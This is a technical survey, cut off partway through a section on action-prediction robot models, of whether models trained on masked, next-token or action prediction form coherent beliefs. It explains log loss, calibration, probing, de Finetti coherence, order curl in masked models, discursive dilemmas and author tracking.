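# Whether models trained on masked prediction or action prediction develop coherent beliefs about the world

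## Prediction training, belief and coherence: the terms

Most large AI models learn by prediction. A training program hides part of a text, an image, a video or a record of someone's actions, and the model predicts the hidden part. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next prediction more accurate. After billions of rounds, these models can write fluent prose, fill in damaged photographs or steer robot arms.

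Researchers disagree about whether prediction training gives a model a coherent picture of the world. A model that can continue any text can continue an astronomer's and an astrologer's equally well, and nothing obvious in the training forces its outputs about Mars to agree. But the training texts and videos all come from one world, so a model that learns that world's regularities might become consistent as a result. The disagreement is hard to state without first defining some terms, especially "belief".

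### Five prediction objectives

A training objective is the quantity a model is trained to minimize or maximize. The five objectives below are all self-supervised, meaning that the right answers come from the data itself, without anyone labeling it.

In masked prediction, the program hides parts of the input and the model fills them in. *BERT* (2018), which popularized the method for text, gives the example "my dog is hairy". The program picks the fourth word and usually replaces it with a blank marker. The model then has to give "hairy" a high probability, and can use the words on both sides of the gap to do so. Only 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) become targets, and the program replaces a tenth of those with a random token instead of the marker (*BERT*, 2018; *Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

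Chatbots begin their training with next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The training program then reveals the actual next token, adjusts the model's parameters and moves forward one token.

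Pixel infilling is masked prediction for images and video. For example, the model receives a photograph of a dog on a lawn that has been divided into small squares, most of them blanked out. It outputs color values for the missing squares, and the loss is typically the squared difference from the real values. Every pixel counts equally, so the exact position of each blade of grass matters as much to the score as whether the dog has a fourth leg.

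Latent prediction tries to avoid that problem. One network, the encoder, summarizes the hidden part of the photograph as a list of numbers, and the model predicts that list instead of the pixels. The summary can leave out the grass. But prediction would be trivial if the encoder produced the same list for every photograph, so designers add safeguards, such as computing the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Training determines what the summary keeps, which may differ from what a person would keep.

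The last objective, action prediction, trains a model to output what a recorded person or robot did next. Suppose an operator steers a robot arm towards a cup while a computer stores the camera images and the motor commands. At each step the model receives the record so far and the task, and training raises the probability of the command that the operator actually sent. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the standard version, behavior cloning, as

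$$\max_\theta \sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g),$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action, $h_t$ the history of observations and earlier actions, $g$ the task, and $\pi_\theta$ the model's probability for the action. Some robot models, RT-2 and OpenVLA among them, chop actions into tokens and train on them much as a language model trains on words. The target is always what the operator did. What happened to the cup afterwards enters only as input to the next step.

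### Log loss and calibration

The behavior-cloning formula is log loss with the sign flipped, and the two text objectives also use log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred. If the model gives "Louisiana" a probability of 0.8 and the text continues with "Louisiana", the loss is $-\ln 0.8$, about 0.22. At 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The loss for a whole passage is the sum of the losses for its individual tokens. No term in that sum compares the model's answer to one prompt with its answer to another, so the objective doesn't directly reward coherence.

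Log loss directly rewards calibration, which means that claims a model gives 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time. Over many cases, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each outcome a probability equal to how often it occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If each question has two possible answers, the model's average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673.

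Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds such corrections, but the assumption is mild and their experiments are consistent with it. Nearly all the models trained only on prediction were well calibrated when they gave brief answers to trivia and mathematics questions. The same models were badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step first, presumably because a model can't adjust its confidence in an answer it has not yet worked out.

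### What post-training adds

After training a chat model on prediction, a phase called pretraining, developers apply post-training. One method, instruction tuning, continues training on examples of good replies. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely, often with a second model that has learned to imitate the raters. A rater may well mark down an answer for contradicting itself, a penalty that next-token prediction doesn't include.

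Post-training also changes how a model handles probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. All six answered more questions correctly afterward, but their calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers) also rose. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 went from 74.0% to 79.3% correct, while its calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.109. The calibration error of a small Gemma 3 model rose much more, from 0.062 to 0.421.

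The kind of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models of one lineage and found that the version tuned on example replies, still with log loss, stayed better calibrated than the version trained further to favor the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Benchmark scoring may be part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average. The problem extends beyond question answering. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested three model families by asking models to draw at random from a distribution they could describe. In all three, the instruction-tuned models strayed further from the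 distribution than their pretrained versions, though the pretrained versions were not reliable either.

Whether a chatbot contradicts itself doesn't show whether prediction training produces coherence. Evidence about that has to come from pretrained models, or from models that researchers train from scratch on data they control.

### Three ways to read a belief

A model's belief here means whatever the model treats as true. This use of the word doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Researchers infer beliefs from a model's answers, the probabilities it assigns or its internal activity, and these three methods can give different results.

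A model's answer to a single question depends on how the question is worded, so Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, pooled many answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they gave the model 16 differently worded questions and decisions. They assumed that all 16 responses reflected one number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and tested whether the number inferred from some responses predicted the others. It put the held-out responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weak ones.

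Probabilities come through two channels. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that a model can express 80% confidence in an album title by giving the title itself a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to a sentence that names the album and adds "I am 80% sure of it". Nobody knows which channel carries the model's real degree of confidence, if either does. For the first channel, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and computing

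$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)},$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of replies that agree and $ds(p)$ that of replies that disagree. If "yes" and its variants get 0.45, "no" and its variants get 0.15, and evasions get the rest, the model's credence (its degree of belief) is 0.75.

The second channel works better than one might expect. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a single probability stated in words had over 90% of the predictive power of all the responses together, for the best models. But it is somewhat sensitive to how the answer is presented. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models an answer either as their own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked.

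The third source is the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from the numbers inside the model, such as whether the sentence it has just processed is true. A probe can detect something other than what it was meant to. Herrmann and Levinstein tested one that was over 80% accurate on plain statements, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They now treat an internal state as belief-like only if it is accurate on settled facts, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because many other properties are just as coherent as truth. One of their examples is whether most Westerners believe a statement.

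### Whether "belief" applies at all

Some researchers think it is a mistake to apply terms like "belief" to language models. In the best-known objection, which Herrmann and Levinstein quote, Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product.

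Hofweber and colleagues have a subtler objection that survives that reply better. They grant that a model may represent the world, but argue that a belief, unlike an imagining, has gone wrong if it is false. The states of a purely pretrained model have gone wrong only if they predict the text badly, so a false but simple picture of the world that predicted the text well would not have gone wrong. Norms of rationality therefore don't apply to such a model, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Its training text is full of contradictions, so requiring it to be coherent would conflict with what it is supposed to learn.

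They judge post-trained models differently. If human raters reward truthfulness, then representing the truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states, and it is fair to expect those states to be coherent. Pretraining on text chosen for its truth could have the same effect, as could a camera that connects the model to its surroundings. Hase and colleagues, whose paper shares four authors with the other one, are less sure. A language model may be more like a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text, each with their own beliefs, or like a database whose builders are responsible for its contradictions. They say it is unknown how far current tuning gives a model beliefs of its own.

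The case for still using the word "belief" is mostly practical. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) borrow it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we might as well call a raccoon's informational state a belief, since any technical substitute would play the same part in predicting what the raccoon does. On this view belief comes in degrees, and the models of 2021 had little of it. The models in that study were tiny by current standards, and they gave matching answers to reworded questions 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another. Smolin and Wilder's results make the practical case much stronger for today's best models, though they concede that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

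The thin, predictive sense of belief is enough for asking whether a model's outputs are coherent. The objection from Hofweber and colleagues still matters for interpreting incoherence, because a pretrained model that affirms both a claim and its denial may simply be an accurate model of people who disagree. Their distinction between pretrained and tuned models may be less sharp than they suggest, though. If evolution could give some human brain states the function of tracking truth merely because this helped with something else, prediction training might do the same for some of a model's internal states.

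### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Logical coherence means that the claims a model accepts do not contradict one another. Probabilistic coherence means that its probabilities for related claims obey the laws of probability, which a 90% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain would break. Neither requires the claims to be true. A model could believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that the national parliament sits in the capital, that parliament therefore sits in Sydney, and that Canberra is not the capital. These beliefs are consistent, but most of them are false. Accuracy is how well a model's claims match the world. Complete accuracy would guarantee logical coherence, because truths never contradict each other, but a model that is right 95% of the time can still contradict itself in the remaining 5%.

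Calibration is a separate property, and it doesn't guarantee coherence either. For example, a model might forecast the weather for five cloudless days and five overcast ones, with rain on all the overcast days and one of the cloudless days. Asked each morning whether it will rain, the model always answers 0.6, and it rains on six of the ten days. Asked whether it will stay dry, the model answers 0.8 on cloudless mornings, and four of those five days stay dry. It answers 0 on overcast mornings, and none of those days stay dry. The model is calibrated because each answer matches how often the event happens on the days it gives that answer. But its answers are incoherent, because on a cloudless morning the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

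### De Finetti's bets

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained what is wrong with such numbers by treating a probability as the fair price of a bet. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6, the fair price of a ticket that returns 1.00 if it rains is 0.60. If the model also gives 0.6 to no rain, the opposite ticket has the same price. Someone who buys both tickets at these prices pays 1.20 and gets back 1.00, because exactly one ticket pays out, and so loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If both probabilities are 0.4, someone who sells both tickets at the model's prices receives 0.80 and must pay out 1.00, so they also lose 0.20.

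Under de Finetti's criterion, a set of probabilities is coherent when no finite combination of such bets, bought or sold at the model's own prices, guarantees the model a loss. This holds exactly when all the probabilities could have come from a single joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete combination of facts. Researchers can check this without knowing the weather, which makes the criterion attractive for testing language models, and they have found models that fail it.

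A language model has no money to lose, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it had any. Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce that doesn't involve bets. It scores each probability by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain score $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whether or not it rains, while the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. The argument has force only for something that aims at truth, and whether pretrained models do is disputed.

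### World models

A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change. A world model of chess, for example, represents where the pieces are and what a move does to them. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

A model can have a world model without coherent beliefs, or the reverse, though people often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second. It might track a chess position accurately while picking moves but contradict itself when asked about that position, because its answers don't draw on the representation it uses to play. It might also contain several world models, such as a geographer's and a flat-earther's, and switch between them depending on the prompt. Conversely, a long enough table of mutually consistent sentences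 about chess would pass any coherence test on those sentences without representing a board. A probe that recovers the position of the pieces therefore supports only the claim that the model has a world model. Testing for coherence requires asking the model about several related claims and comparing its answers.

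## Theory: what a text predictor gains from consistency

Log loss never compares a model's answers to two different prompts, so prediction training can reward consistency only indirectly. Predicting text well almost automatically makes the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text consistent with each other. It need not make the claims in those texts consistent, because a model that perfectly predicts people who disagree will reproduce their disagreement.

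### The best predictor copies its data

Suppose that in the training text the words "The museum is" lead to "open" 70% of the time and to "closed" 30% of the time. A model that gives "open" a probability of $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q).$$

At $q=0.5$ this comes to 0.693, and at $q=0.9$ to 0.765. The minimum is 0.611, at $q=0.7$, which is exactly the frequency in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general rule, which one can write as

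$$\text{average loss}=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the data and $q$ the model's. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the data are, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A model therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing, for every context, the data's conditional distribution of what comes next.

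The rule applies only to contexts that occur in the data. If a question never appears there, the model's answer doesn't affect the loss, and its consistency with the model's other answers depends on how the model generalizes.

A model can also fit its training data well and still state falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining as density estimation, or fitting a probability distribution to data. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no factual errors, but it would fit the data terribly. They prove that well-trained models should make some errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors can also be contradictory. When the researchers asked the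 chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A model with perfectly coherent probabilities can do this if it spreads them over many dates and draws one at random each time.

### Next-token models define one joint distribution

A next-token model's probabilities for whole texts can't conflict. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

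$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

At each step, the model's next-token probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, and these products add up to 1 over all possible texts of length $n$. The model therefore defines a single joint distribution, whatever its parameters are. Young, Chen and You (2023) point out in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* that this holds even for an untrained model. Such a model produces gibberish, but nobody could use de Finetti's method to guarantee a profit by betting against it on which text will appear.

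Every other conditional distribution, such as that of the first token given the second, follows from the joint distribution by arithmetic. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that for a true probability distribution, multiplying the tokens' conditional probabilities from right to left, or in any other order, must give the same result. For long texts, deriving these other conditionals from the joint distribution involves too many alternatives to compute, so anyone who wants to know which sentence probably came before a given one has to ask the model in words. The reply is another forward prediction, from a different prompt, and nothing makes it agree with the backward probability that the joint distribution implies.

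### Masked models can contradict themselves

A masked model's predictions are not guaranteed to fit a single joint distribution, because the model outputs more independent probabilities than a joint distribution has free parameters. Young and colleagues give a formula for counting these probabilities. The simplest case is a two-token text in which each token is either "yes" or "no".

| Source of the numbers | What has to be specified | Free numbers |
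|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution | Probabilities of the four possible texts, which must add up to 1 | 3 |
| Next-token prediction | Probability that the first token is "yes"; probability that the second is "yes" after a "yes" and after a "no" | 3 |
| Single-mask prediction | Probability that the first token is "yes" for each value of the second; probability that the second is "yes" for each value of the first | 4 |

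With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and a text of length $L$, the joint distribution has $|V|^L-1$ free numbers, while single-mask prediction has $L(|V|^L-|V|^{L-1})$. For a 100-token text and a realistic vocabulary, that is about 100 times as many as the joint distribution needs. Masks that cover several tokens add more. This count shows only that masked models can be inconsistent. Young and colleagues leave open how the inconsistencies arise during training.

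For two positions with two options each, it is easy to check whether the predictions are compatible. Young and colleagues use a condition that Barry Arnold and James Press discussed in 1989. One of their examples is a sentence about pets that could begin with "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" or "White dogs". If a model's predictions all come from one joint distribution, they satisfy

$$\frac{P(\text{cats}\mid\text{brown})}{P(\text{dogs}\mid\text{brown})}\times\frac{P(\text{brown}\mid\text{dogs})}{P(\text{white}\mid\text{dogs})}=\frac{P(\text{brown}\mid\text{cats})}{P(\text{white}\mid\text{cats})}\times\frac{P(\text{cats}\mid\text{white})}{P(\text{dogs}\mid\text{white})}.$$

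Both sides equal the probability of "Brown cats" divided by that of "White dogs". The left side uses "Brown dogs" as the intermediate step, and the right side uses "White cats".

Now suppose that a model completes "Brown" with "cats" 80% of the time and "dogs" 20% of the time, and is split fifty-fifty in the other three cases. The left side is $4\times1=4$ and the right side is $1\times1=1$, so no joint distribution fits. The model's predictions of the animal depend heavily on the color, but its predictions of the color don't depend on the animal. This is inconsistent because if knowing the color helps to predict the animal, knowing the animal must also help to predict the color. Raising the probability of "brown" given "cats" to 0.8 makes the predictions consistent. "Brown cats" is then four times as likely as each of the other three combinations.

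### Order curl

Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, studies the same kind of conflict in diffusion language models, which start from a heavily masked text and fill it in gradually, in any order. Suppose the visible text is $S$ and there are gaps at positions $i$ and $j$. The model can put token $a$ in the first gap and then token $b$ in the second, or fill the gaps in the opposite order. Order curl is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of reaching the same result by the two routes:

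$$C=\ln\frac{q(x_i=a\mid S)\;q(x_j=b\mid S,\,x_i=a)}{q(x_j=b\mid S)\;q(x_i=a\mid S,\,x_j=b)}.$$

If the order makes no difference, the curl is zero. *CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) gives a toy example in which it makes a large difference. The probability of "yes, yes" is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ when starting with the second word, but $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ when starting with the first. The curl is $\ln(0.81/0.01)=\ln 81$, or about 4.4. For texts with more gaps, Kim proves that the log-ratio between any two orders is a sum of curls, one for each swap of neighboring steps needed to turn one order into the other.

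Kim also proves that the curl is zero for a perfect masked predictor. If a model has learned the data's exact distribution for every gap and every choice of visible text, its two probabilities on either route multiply to the data's probability of the pair, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Incompatibility therefore comes from imperfect learning, for example because the network is too small or training rarely covered some patterns of masks, and the masked objective doesn't favor it. Wagner and colleagues mention a simple masked model that is never incompatible, because it fills every gap using the same counts of how often short runs of words occur in a corpus.

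More accurate prediction also limits how large the curl can be. The four true log probabilities cancel out, so if each of the model's log probabilities is off by at most 0.05, the curl is at most 0.2. But training mainly reduces the average error, so the curl can stay large in rare contexts. Trained masked models do make measurably incompatible predictions. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) found that making the predictions for pairs of tokens nearly compatible occasionally improved them, as one would expect if the incompatibility is a kind of error. However, zero curl doesn't show that a model predicts well, since a model that gives every token the same probability everywhere also has zero curl.

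### Texts and claims

These results concern coherence over strings of text and don't establish coherence over claims. The probability that a next-token model gives to the string "Warsaw lies north of Berlin" is the probability that the sentence comes next, which would usually be tiny even if everyone believed it. It has to fit the probabilities of other strings, so it can't exceed the probability of "Warsaw lies north". But the laws of probability for strings allow "yes" to be likely after both "Is Warsaw north of Berlin?" and "Is Berlin north of Warsaw?", because the two answers belong to different texts and people who write texts make mistakes.

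Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, report that the masked model XLM-RoBERTa put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. They suggest that such contradictions can arise even if each person who wrote the training text is consistent.

| | Open on Mondays ($p$) | Free entry ($q$) | Both ($p$ and $q$) |
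|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Share who say yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority answer | yes | yes | no |

If the three authors write equally often about each question, a model that has minimized its log loss gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 for whether the museum is open on Mondays, 2/3 for whether entry is free, and 1/3 for whether both are true. These probabilities are coherent because they are the chances that an author picked at random would answer "yes". But if the model always gives its most probable answer, it answers "yes" to the first two questions and "no" to the third, which is inconsistent.

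Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. Majority voting can produce it only when the claims include a set of three or more that can't all be true together, although the claims in any smaller subset could be. Here the set is $p$, $q$ and "not both". The contradiction comes from forcing a yes or no answer to each claim, and a single careful person with the same probabilities who had to answer that way would contradict themselves too.

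Betz and Richardson tested the idea on 120 simulated societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items and wrote texts in an artificial language about which items rank above which. The researchers trained a separate model on each society's texts, then masked the word for "above" or "below" in a sentence and took the model's probability for each as its degree of belief. They compared this with a vote ratio, which counts 1 for each author who would assert the sentence, 0 for each who would deny it, and 0.5 for each who takes no position. The two matched closely when more than two thirds of the authors took a position, with a mean squared difference between 0.010 and 0.024. When none did, the difference was between 0.117 and 0.197.

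Some models violated up to one in five of the tested constraints of the form "if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c". Violations in the models' beliefs correlated with violations in the vote ratios, at $r=0.54$. This moderately supports the voting explanation, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and texts by authors who disagree may simply be harder to learn from. The test is also stricter than the laws of probability, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that a model's probabilities were incoherent. Given three claims that can't all be true, the test flags a violation whenever the two lowest degrees of belief add up to more than 1. The museum example would fail, since $p$, $q$ and "not both" each get 2/3.

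### When different people write about different claims

The shares in the museum example are coherent only because the same three people answer every question. In real text, different people often write about different questions. Suppose people discuss whether a certain house has a ghost mainly on a ghost hunters' forum, where 80% of posts say that it does. They discuss whether ghosts exist mainly on a skeptics' forum, where 30% of posts say that they do. Every writer may be consistent. But a model that matches these frequencies, and can't tell from the context which forum it is predicting, gives a probability of 0.8 to the house having a ghost and 0.3 to ghosts existing. This is incoherent, because if the house has a ghost, then ghosts exist, so the first probability shouldn't exceed the second. More training won't help, because these probabilities already minimize the loss.

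Vote ratios can also be incoherent when authors don't disagree but leave some comparisons unstated. In half of Betz and Richardson's societies, authors could compare only items fewer than 50 places apart. If every author ranks a 30 places above b, and b 30 places above c, nobody can say that a is above c, because they are 60 places apart. The vote ratios for a above b, b above c and a above c are then 1, 1 and 0.5, which no joint distribution allows. But the 0.5 is only a convention for pairs that nobody compares, and a trained model might well infer correctly that a is above c.

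Ordinary writers also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, so the frequency of a claim in text is a poor guide to how many people believe it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) use this habit in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They assume Gricean authors, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative without wasting words. Such an author who has just written "I have two dogs" is unlikely to add "I have a dog". They prove that if all the training text comes from such authors and a model has learned its distribution perfectly, one can tell from the model's probabilities whether one sentence entails another. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes the resulting test, which combines the log probabilities of sentence pairs into a score that is close to zero when there is entailment.

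So an ideal model's probabilities for strings contain a good deal of information about logic. But extracting it requires a separate calculation, and the proof doesn't imply that the model's own answers are consistent with the entailments.

### Tracking the author

In the ghost example, the model couldn't identify the forum. Text usually contains clues to its source, though, and a model that uses them makes more consistent predictions. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, so a model that infers the author's type from the first few sentences can predict the rest better.

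Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each, without labelling the authors. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the type that believes everything. Halfway through an article, a probe could identify the author type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. Individual articles were about as coherent as their authors, but the collection contradicted itself. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to have its own belief about any given proposition, and that only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

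The forum post *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World* reaches a similar conclusion, describing what language models have as "a bunch of fragments". Having several models of the world isn't incoherent in itself. The post gives the example of biologists, who use rules of thumb when thinking about a hormone even though they also know chemistry. But a coherent thinker has to know when each model applies, and prediction training rewards this only to the extent that it helps predict the text.

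A model can also gain from tracking whether an author is reliable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculate how much. In their simplified corpus, each text states two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both statements are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the facts can check the first statement against them and use the result to predict the second. If there are very many possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second answer by

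$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

The gain is 0.693 when half the texts are correct, but only 0.056 when 99% are.

The argument depends on the assumption that true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false near false. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on news articles whose events annotators had labeled as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). This is thin evidence, because the "false" label marks events that an article reports as not having happened, and that report may be accurate. In the simplified corpus, "truth" also only means the most frequent answer for each subject, so the model gains from tracking whether statements agree with that answer.

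### Modeling the world behind the text

Authors disagree, but they all live in the same world, and modeling that world may be the best way to predict what they write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare pretraining to predicting what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. People write things down, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect, filter and tokenize it. To predict the camera's output well, a model has to infer the state of the world from the text so far, then predict what else people would write in such a world.

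The same unstated fact can affect texts by people who don't know each other. For example, a report on a football match in Manchester might mention a sodden pitch. If a model infers that it rained there that day, it can better predict a local commuter's complaint about wet shoes and a notice that a cricket match has been cancelled. A model that assumed rain for one of these texts and sunshine for another would predict them worse.

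Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a large model would simulate only the author of a text and not the author's surroundings. What people write depends heavily on what is going on around them, so modeling the author well requires modeling the surroundings too.

This argument assumes that modeling the world improves prediction enough to justify the limited network capacity it uses, and that training finds such a solution. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the returns diminish, and they expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things crudely. They also think some versions of a rival view, that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics, are still plausible.

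Even if the argument is right, it supports coherent internal states more than coherent answers. A model with a flawless picture of the solar system should still predict astrology when the text comes from an astrologer. The objective also doesn't require the internal picture to be true. If a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera, a program that predicts the footage does equally well whether or not it represents the theft. Likewise, a model predicts just as well with the false but simple picture of the world that Hofweber and colleagues describe as with a true one.

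### One account is cheaper to store than many

Another argument for consistency starts from the link between prediction and compression. An efficient code uses $-\log_2 q$ bits for a token with probability $q$, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Apart from the unit, this is log loss, so a model with a lower loss can compress its training text into fewer bits. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best model $M$ of some data $D$ minimizes $L(M)+L(D\mid M)$, the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. If many claims follow from one consistent account, a model can store that account instead of each claim separately.

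Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, works this out for a corpus in which each mathematics problem appears with both a right and a wrong answer. The total is

$$L(T_1)+L(T_2)+L(\{z_i\})+\sum_i L(a_i\mid T_{z_i}),$$

where $T_1$ is the correct system of rules, $T_2$ is whatever produces the wrong answers, $z_i$ records which of the two produced answer $a_i$, and the last term is the cost of the answers once the rules are known. Suppose there are 1,000 problems, each with a wrong answer drawn at random from 16 possibilities. Recording the wrong answers takes 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in all. But if they all come from one false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$, a description of the rule can replace the whole list. And this false rule is no longer than the correct one, $ab+ac$. Compression should therefore work against scattered errors,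 but it gives no advantage to truth over a consistent falsehood.

All this describes an idealized learner. Ordinary training directly minimizes only the loss on the data, and a large network may have enough capacity to memorize exceptions. Krestnikov uses the argument to motivate experiments and does not present it as a theorem about neural networks. Those experiments did not confirm compression as the mechanism.

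Even an ideal learner would have no reason to merge two rival accounts. Krestnikov's formula includes both systems of rules, along with a record of which one produced each answer. For a corpus by geographers and flat-earthers, the shortest description would store their shared claims once, along with two separate accounts of the Earth's shape and whatever is needed to work out who is writing.

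## Theory: what predicting actions can reveal about the world

A model can predict a demonstrator's actions perfectly without using any knowledge of what those actions achieve, because the training objective rewards it only for giving a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. This holds even when the training data contains evidence about cause and effect, such as thousands of examples of a gripper closing and a cup rising.

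### A perfect imitator copies mistakes

Action prediction often uses log loss, so the best possible model reproduces the frequencies in its data, as a text predictor does. Suppose a robot's operator grips a wet cup by the handle 90% of the time and by the rim 10%. Handle grips lift the cup 95% of the time, but rim grips only 20%. A perfect imitator also grips the rim 10% of the time. If it did so less often, it would lift more cups, but its loss would go up.

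The imitator also can't copy choices that depend on something missing from the record. Suppose the operator knows which cups are full and uses both robot arms for those, but the camera images don't show the difference. If half the cups are full, a perfect imitator uses both arms half the time, whether or not the cup is full. It uses both arms as often as the operator does, but it handles half the cups wrongly.

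### Imagining a future before acting

Some newer robot models first predict what will happen, for example by generating a short video, and then infer an action that matches the prediction. This looks more like understanding than copying actions does. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) compares such a system with a direct imitator and a planner. Below, $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is an action and $y$ is what happens afterward.

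| System | What it learns | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitator | $P(a\mid h)$ | Draws an action from these probabilities |
| Future-first imitator | $P(y\mid h)$ and $P(a\mid h,y)$ | Draws a future, then an action that goes with it |
| Planner | $P(y\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))$ | Predicts the outcome of each candidate action and takes the best |

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone sets the action from outside, whatever the demonstrator would have chosen.

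Yu proves that if both imitators learn perfectly from the same demonstrations, they behave identically, because

$$\sum_y P(y\mid h)\,P(a\mid h,y)=P(a\mid h).$$

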